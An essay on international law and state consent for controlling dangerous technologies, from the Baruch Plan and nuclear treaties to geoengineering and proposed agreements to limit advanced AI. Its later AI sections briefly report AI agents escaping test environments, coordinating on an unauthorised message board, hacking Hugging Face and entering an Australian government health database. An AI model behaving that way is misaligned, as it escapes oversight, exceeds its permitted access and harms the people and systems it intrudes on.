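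The two sides narrowed their differences. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko accepted majority decisions in the routine work of inspection. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further.

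Several American critics thought at the time that the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war. Wallace was right that no vote could restrain a great power without force, but the veto had some legal importance because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Without a veto, they could have obtained Security Council authorization for a war against the Soviet Union.

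In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and other new technologies. They call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. One cause was the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have withdrawn, keeping its bombs and what it had learned. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Inspection posed a similar problem, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet factories to bomb.

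Both governments also wanted the bomb. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build one. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who judged forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. American officials relied on theirs to deter the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A rule against vetoes could not have solved this problem, because both countries had to accept the rule before it could bind them.

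### A treaty for most states and a treaty for the rest

Two later treaties required less than the Baruch Plan would have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids all other members from acquiring them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and usually called the ban treaty, bans them for every state that joins.

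| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 2021 |
| Who may keep nuclear weapons | The five states that tested them before 1967 | Nobody |
| Nuclear-armed members | Five | None |
| Notice needed to leave | Three months | Twelve months, or longer if the state is at war |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. Members other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) calls the treaty's discriminatory aspects "fundamental". It notes that the Soviet Union proposed something similar in 1947, and argues that such a treaty in 1948, when only one country had a few bombs, could have slowed or even prevented the arms race. That seems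 optimistic, since Stalin's bomb programme was well under way by then.

About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, mainly because each is safer if its neighbours don't have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. As of 2026, nine do. American alliances and pressure are part of the reason, but the treaty is good evidence that states will consent to serious restraint, and even to inspection, when they want the same from others.

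The weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the few states that stay outside it or try to leave. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced in March 1993 that it was leaving, but suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ran out. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and said it needed to give only one more day's notice. The other members have never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to abandon its weapons and return to the treaty.

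North Korea consented in advance to such Security Council orders when it joined the United Nations, but it ignored them and built more bombs. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. Baruch's worry that vetoes would protect violators therefore looks more reasonable for a small state with a powerful ally than it did for the Soviet Union.

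The supporters of the ban treaty, by contrast, set out to write rules that the nuclear-armed states could not block. They negotiated under procedures that allowed a vote, and on 7 July 2017 they adopted the text by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against, Singapore abstaining and all nine nuclear-armed states absent. Parke's *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) reports that the treaty had 101 signatories and parties by December 2026. Its first review conference ended that month. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

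The vote let states exposed to nuclear war say that they do not accept the risk, but it gave them no means of ending it, because the nuclear-armed states stayed out and the ban is unlikely to bind them as custom. In 2018 the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that they would never join the ban and rejected any claim that it was contributing to customary law. Persistent objectors make such statements to avoid being bound by an emerging customary rule.

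The nuclear-armed states argue that their weapons prevent major wars and so protect other countries too. If so, those countries receive a benefit as well as a risk, but they have little say over either. Most of the world's governments rejected this trade-off by voting for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Supporters of the ban hope that it will stigmatize the weapons and eventually change policy in the nuclear-armed states. That change would have to come through voters, banks and allies, because no court or majority of states can compel it.

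### Who sets the world's temperature?

The best-known method of solar geoengineering is to send aircraft into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, to spray fine particles that reflect sunlight. This could cool the planet within a year or two, and a single large country could probably afford it. No country has tried it on a large scale.

Solar geoengineering reverses the free-rider problem that leads states to do too little to cut emissions, because a single state could cool the planet too much. Suppose five states want cooling of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 degrees. If any state may act alone, the one that wants the most cooling will lower the temperature by 1.5 degrees, and the others cannot easily undo it. A majority vote would settle on 0.5 degrees, since three states want at least that much and three want no more. If all five had to agree, there would be no cooling.

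States would argue about the side effects of solar geoengineering as well as the temperature. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, lists possible changes in rainfall, disruption of the monsoon and damage to the ozone layer. Some regions would suffer more than others. Spraying would not remove carbon dioxide, so governments might have to continue it for centuries. If they stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return very quickly, an effect called termination shock. Other states would do well to object early, because forcing a country to stop after decades could itself be a disaster.

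No treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering, but Sulyok argues that the customary duty to prevent harm already limits it. She distinguishes three ways to read that duty:

1. It forbids spraying as long as nobody can rule out harm to other states.
2. It permits spraying with safeguards, such as caution, openness and a prior assessment of the environmental effects.
3. It permits spraying as long as the state takes reasonable steps to reduce and repair the side effects.

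Sulyok favours a strong reading and gives good reasons to reject the weakest one. The duty already applies when harm is only a risk. In a case about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice also reasoned that a state cannot be preventing something it is actively taking part in. A complete ban is harder to derive from a duty of due diligence, and Sulyok acknowledges that no court has yet found a breach without material harm. The second reading fits existing law best, but its safeguards are vague and it is useful only if a state can spray without seriously harming its neighbours.

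A government could also defend spraying as a way to meet its duty to prevent harm, since that duty covers harm from warming, though Sulyok does not argue this. In a hypothetical case, warming would cause 10 units of damage in each of ten states. Spraying would reduce the damage to 3 in nine of them but raise it to 15 in the tenth by weakening its monsoon, so total damage would fall from 100 to 42. The strictest reading of the duty would still forbid spraying because of the harm to the tenth state. Critics could also reply that the government should cut its emissions first, and that helping nine states does not entitle it to harm a tenth. That reply is less convincing if emissions cuts have come too late to prevent most of the damage.

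Sulyok thinks a treaty allowing spraying could set aside the duty to prevent harm only if every potentially affected state consented, because a treaty cannot impose burdens on non-parties without their agreement. The consent requirement would then protect the states exposed to a risk, although it usually protects the state creating one. In the example, the nine states gain 63 between them and could easily compensate the tenth for its extra loss of 5. But the tenth could hold out for much more, and in reality nearly every country might claim to be affected.

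Changing the customary rule would be just as difficult, because new custom has to reflect the practice of specially affected states. Sulyok draws on an opinion by Judge Weeramantry about nuclear weapons to argue that these states must include those that would suffer from spraying as well as those able to do it.

### A non-use agreement

Hundreds of scholars have signed an open letter calling for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Under the proposed agreement, governments would not deploy the technology, test it outdoors, fund its development or grant patents on it. In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a narrower, EU-wide moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments.

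Supporters of an agreement not to use solar geoengineering doubt that any institution could govern it fairly, particularly for poor countries. They also fear that cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Such an agreement may be easier to reach before anyone has started, because no country yet depends on spraying, whereas nuclear-armed states would have to give up weapons they rely on. It would also be hard to break the agreement secretly, since cooling the planet would take many flights every year and satellites could detect the particles.

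Opponents of a ban on experiments reply that it would leave everyone ignorant of a technology that some government may use anyway. If a heatwave killed millions, a desperate government might start spraying with little idea of the consequences. Research could also show that the method is more dangerous than people think, which would make restraint easier to defend. The state most likely to use the technology might also stay out of the ban.

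The case for a moratorium on deployment seems stronger than the case for ending research. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to stop individual states from acting on their own estimates, but also to improve and share those estimates. Open research with international oversight would do both, as long as governments did not treat it as a first step towards deployment.

States have not agreed on either course. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to carry out geoengineering, apart from small studies, until there were adequate controls. The request is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. In February 2024 Switzerland withdrew a proposal for further work on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly after African countries objected. This deadlock helps a country that wants to act alone, because the prevention duty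 remains the main legal obstacle.

### Powers to protect a vulnerable world

Spraying on a global scale and building nuclear weapons are both still projects for states. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article, Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a small group could do comparable damage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument runs roughly as follows:

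1. If technology keeps advancing, it may eventually make mass destruction easy.
2. Among the many people and states able to cause it, some would do so out of malice, error or self-interest.
3. Governments cannot now watch everyone closely enough to stop them, and the world cannot reliably make every state act.
4. Unless both of these things change, the devastation of civilization would then be extremely likely.

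The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of a million people had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilization in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so that year would be 63 per cent. Preventing this would take extremely thorough surveillance and a global authority able to act inside any country, because a single state that refused to cooperate could shelter the people who do the damage. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that a technology giving individuals this power isn't coming, though he does not claim to know that it is.

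*What if states don't listen?* makes a similar case for limiting state sovereignty. One of its examples is Indonesia, which stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu with foreign laboratories, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. Yet that dispute ended in a bargain in 2011, when states agreed on a system that linked samples to a share of the benefits.

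The essay also addresses the fear that strong countries would enforce the rules only against weak ones, arguing that stopping some catastrophes is better than stopping none. That may be true for a pathogen in a poor country's laboratory, but an authority that cannot inspect the great powers leaves out the countries with the most advanced laboratories and the largest arsenals.

A graver objection is that the authority would itself be a catastrophic risk. If a dictator or a faction captured a body with worldwide surveillance and overwhelming force, no free country would remain to resist it, and its rule might last indefinitely. Bostrom recognizes this danger. Suppose that the yearly risk of a technological catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and the authority would cut that to 0.02 per cent. The authority is worth having if its own yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is 0.05 per cent but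 not if it is 0.1 per cent, and nobody can estimate either risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

The risk that an international authority will abuse its power depends partly on what it has to control. The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan could have left most activities unmonitored, because atomic bombs need uranium or thorium and large, visible plants. If someone could make a pathogen from common materials, inspectors would have to watch people, and the power to watch everyone is much easier to abuse. Everyone would be exposed to that abuse, so if those exposed to a risk must consent to it, any state could veto the creation of the authority.

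## Advanced AI

Companies train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. An international authority could therefore monitor the chips, as the Baruch Plan's authority would have monitored uranium, without monitoring most people. But dangerous systems may soon need less hardware, and governments disagree about the purpose of such an authority.

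### Restraint, race or shared benefit

Some researchers think advanced AI calls for mutual restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Such a system might pursue goals of its own and wipe out humanity, so one reckless developer would endanger every country. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

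Others see AI development as a race between countries. If the leading country gains a lasting economic or military advantage, a government may fear coming second more than it fears an accident.

Many governments outside the United States and China are more concerned with getting a fair share of AI's benefits. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that much national AI policy is about access to computing power, skills and support for local languages. A company can refuse to serve a country, so most AI services are not global public goods. A model comes close to being one if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then copy it. But nobody can recall published weights, so the release of a dangerous model would be subject to the unilateralist's curse.

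A government's estimate of the risk can determine whether it faces a problem of restraint or a race. Suppose two states must each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. Building it carries some chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100, and the chance is the same whether one or both build. If there is no catastrophe, a state that builds alone gains 20 and the other loses 20, but if both build, neither gains anything over the other. The table gives a state's average result.

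| | Risk of 10% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the other pauses | 8 | −4 |
| Both build | −10 | −20 |
| It pauses and the other builds | −28 | −36 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so a treaty would need penalties. At 20 per cent, a state that trusts the other to pause would rather pause too, so a treaty mainly needs good inspections. The threshold between the two cases is a risk of one in six. A government that sees no risk gains nothing from a joint pause, and will refuse one if it expects to win the race.

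### Whose consent is needed?

At first, only a few states would need to restrain AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

A few other governments matter because of the companies they host. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips use. Together, the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could probably stop anyone else from getting large numbers of new AI chips.

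Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, which claims it as a province. Scher and his co-authors suggest following the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

The number of states whose consent matters will grow if AI research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a dangerous system that needed 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years and 14 in six. By then nearly every state, and many private groups, could build one. Limits on chips therefore delay this by only a few years unless governments also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect.

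### What the draft agreement would do to outsiders

Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Parties would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to inspectors. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this, but the draft is detailed enough to show how such a treaty might treat states that refuse it.

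| Article | Effect on a non-party | Possible legal basis | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Parties help, or at least do not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to stop superintelligence there | The parties' promises to one another | Cover for measures that are unlawful |
| VI | It can hardly ever buy AI chips or the machines that make them | A state's freedom not to sell | Protecting a commercial lead |
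| X | Parties may gather intelligence on its AI work and share it | Unsettled | Ordinary spying |
| XII | Parties may sabotage, seize or bomb its AI facilities | Self-defence, on a very broad reading | A pretext for war |

Article I cannot bind non-parties. A party may promise not to obstruct what the others do, but its promise does not make their conduct lawful. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is also responsible. The article also declares that only parties may own AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. This rule has no legal force for non-parties, so the parties would have to rely on refusing to sell them the chips.

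Article VI, which contains that refusal, has the strongest legal basis. States are generally free to choose their trading partners, and in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice did not treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention under customary law. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans but make exceptions for essential security interests, which the United States already uses to defend its chip controls.

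The article nevertheless seems to go further than its purpose requires. A non-party would also need the treaty body's authorisation to buy other advanced chips, including the processors in most phones. Each member of the Executive Council can veto the treaty body's decisions, so China could cite safety to block supplies to an ally of the United States, and the United States could do the same to an ally of China. Both countries must also approve sales of chip-making machines, even between parties, which would let them stop a member from building a rival industry. Non-parties could still rent computing power inside member states, under supervision, though Scher and colleagues suggest ending that too if necessary.

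Article X encourages parties to look for dangerous AI work in non-party states but does not oblige them to. International law has no general ban on spying, and satellite photography raises few legal problems. Hacking into another government's computers is less clearly legal, because many states regard it as a violation of their sovereignty. Inspectors could not enter a non-party's territory without its permission.

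Article XII has the weakest legal basis. It permits "Protective Actions", including military strikes, against parties and non-parties alike. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that right arises "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen. Training a computer program is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one, however dangerous the program might become. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The draft's precedents, which include the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites, show that states take such actions but not that the law allows them.

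Under Article XII, force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and may not keep territory. But the attacking state decides whether the evidence is credible, the other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without authorisation is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted computation, so a country that trained a similar model under the draft could face an air strike.

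Scher and colleagues reply that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a nuclear war. If they are right, withholding chips seems justified, because the parties can resume sales if the danger proves smaller than feared. They cannot undo a bombing, so bombing needs stronger evidence and a judge other than the attacker. Security Council authorisation would also provide a legal basis. The draft mentions an appeal to the Council only as one of several steps to try before force, and those steps are optional in an emergency.

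A small state would not be much freer inside the agreement than outside it. The Executive Council can amend the treaty without the other parties' consent, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any sizeable training run on a member's territory. Joining therefore means delegating consent to two governments that may agree on little besides the value of keeping their lead. A state that refuses for that reason is not free-riding, but the draft treaty would treat it the same as a state that wanted to race to develop advanced AI.

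### When may a party leave?

Under the draft, the limits last indefinitely. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Even then, it could face Protective Actions. Few governments that wanted to leave would be likely to hand over their chips first.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks for terms that governments would find easier to accept. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly set out how a single dissatisfied state can leave. An AI agreement also needs conditions for ending, because its parties would give up large benefits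 that they hope to enjoy once the technology is safe.

His example assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to limit the computation used in training, while some weaker competitors stay outside. He considers several possible tests for relaxing the limit:

- A fixed date is easy to verify, but it says nothing about safety, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race.
- A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments may not share its view of which risks matter.
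- A record free of AI accidents is weak evidence, because the limits themselves may have prevented them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

Nobody can yet write a good test, so Finke proposes that the parties create an organisation to work on one. The agreement would last five years. If the parties could not then agree on conditions for relaxing the limit, they could extend it for two more years or let it end. Until then, a party could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far. The notice is short so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

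In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits stay unless the United States and China both agree to relax them, so either can keep them in force. In Finke's plan, the limits lapse unless the parties agree to continue them, so a government that wants to race can end them by refusing. This default should make the agreement easier to join, since no government risks being trapped, but it also gives the government most eager to race great bargaining power in the fifth year. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead, which would reduce this problem but give the other parties less control.

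Four months is also very little warning if the departing state is one of the leaders in AI, because it would already have its data centres and could start a training run the treaty forbids the day its notice expired. Finke himself would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically build advanced AI.

He thinks a party might also invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental changes of circumstances, if a non-party came close to overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because the article generally covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would foresee this possibility.

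### Does a duty to regulate AI already exist?

A state that rejected every AI treaty might still have a duty to control its developers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it does:

1. Many experts believe that AI might cause human extinction. They do not agree on the probability, but they generally agree that it is above zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences.
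3. This principle is a general principle of international law, so it binds states without a treaty on AI.
4. Human rights law requires states to protect the right to life.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Any probability above zero is too low a threshold for a duty. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths, and a 10 per cent chance means 800 million. Such a duty would treat these risks alike, and would also apply to physics experiments and messages to distant stars. The argument works better if it requires plausible evidence of danger. That evidence has grown since the article appeared, because AI systems have escaped from tests and attacked real computers.

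The second premise states the principle fairly, but precaution may also count against strict rules. If advanced AI would speed up the search for new medicines, a long delay would also lead to deaths. Extinction is still a special case, since a world that delays a medicine can develop it later.

The third premise is the most contested. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and the World Trade Organization's appeal judges had earlier declined to settle its status. The United States has long preferred to call precaution an "approach", partly to avoid implying a binding rule. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice used precaution to help determine how much care the duty to prevent harm requires, which gives precaution legal weight without making it a separate source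 of obligations.

Druzin and colleagues have better support on the right to life. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the UN committee that monitors it says states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. States often dispute whether they owe such duties to people abroad, but that matters less here because extinction would also kill their own residents. Consent is a bigger problem, because the United States is a party to the covenant but China, which signed it in 1998, has never ratified it. The right to life probably binds China as customary law, though it is unclear how much preventive regulation customary law requires.

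Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion leaves the content of the rules mostly open. A government could require companies to test their models and report accidents, and plausibly argue that it had done its duty. The argument is most convincing as a claim that states may not ignore the danger. That claim hardly depends on precaution being a general principle, since the right to life and the duty of prevention already require some care when threats are uncertain.

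### The United Nations in September 2026

At the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI had just published a brief about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The brief described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

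In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) summarises the response for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland wanted stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

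On 23 September France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation reports that China took the opposite position. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

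The Australian case is a simpler test of the prevention duty than extinction because the intrusion has already happened and crossed a border. It also gives Australia an interest in how the United States regulates its companies, which a UN vote cannot protect. The Security Council could order every state to control its AI developers, as it ordered states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, can each veto such an order, and Guterres can only ask them to slow down.

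### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

Two days after Kratsios spoke, the United States announced an agreement with China on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which they promise a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement uses the term "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two commitments.

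The results of AI diplomacy between the United States and China are modest. President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs. The two countries had already held a first conversation about AI within their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

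Progress since then is hard to judge. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had been launched (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the month's talks as still to come. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

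A warning line is easier to agree on than a limit on training because it mostly requires coordination. If Chinese AI agents escaped and began attacking American hospitals, both governments would want to know that it was an accident. Either might still hide an embarrassing failure or delay a warning that revealed what its models could do. Scher and colleagues place secure communication in the second of six stages and binding limits on training in the third and fourth. The agreement may therefore be a useful beginning, though it does not yet require either country to give anything up.

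### Company promises and a European convention

AI companies have made bolder promises than their governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. No state had to ratify the agreement. But each company sets its own thresholds, may change them under pressure from competitors, and faces no legal penalty under the agreement for breaking its promises.

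The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is legally binding on its parties, but it exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use. It also lets each party decide how to apply its principles to private companies. A government could therefore comply fully while a company on its territory trained a superintelligence.

The convention is open to states outside Europe, but few of them helped write it. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states in the negotiations, five from Latin America and the rest rich countries. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia, so China was absent. The United States signed in 2024, but signing does not bind it to the main obligations.

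National law has not filled the gap. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

These jurisdictions still control their own markets. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements, which would not require a treaty or the consent of the United States or China. The European Union's AI Act already places duties on foreign developers that offer their most capable models there, although a critic cited by Schwab and colleagues thinks political pressure has made the act hard to enforce against them. A large market can make testing a condition of sale, as ports can refuse entry to polluting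 ships. But a company may forgo European customers and still train the model, and people in Europe would still bear the risk.
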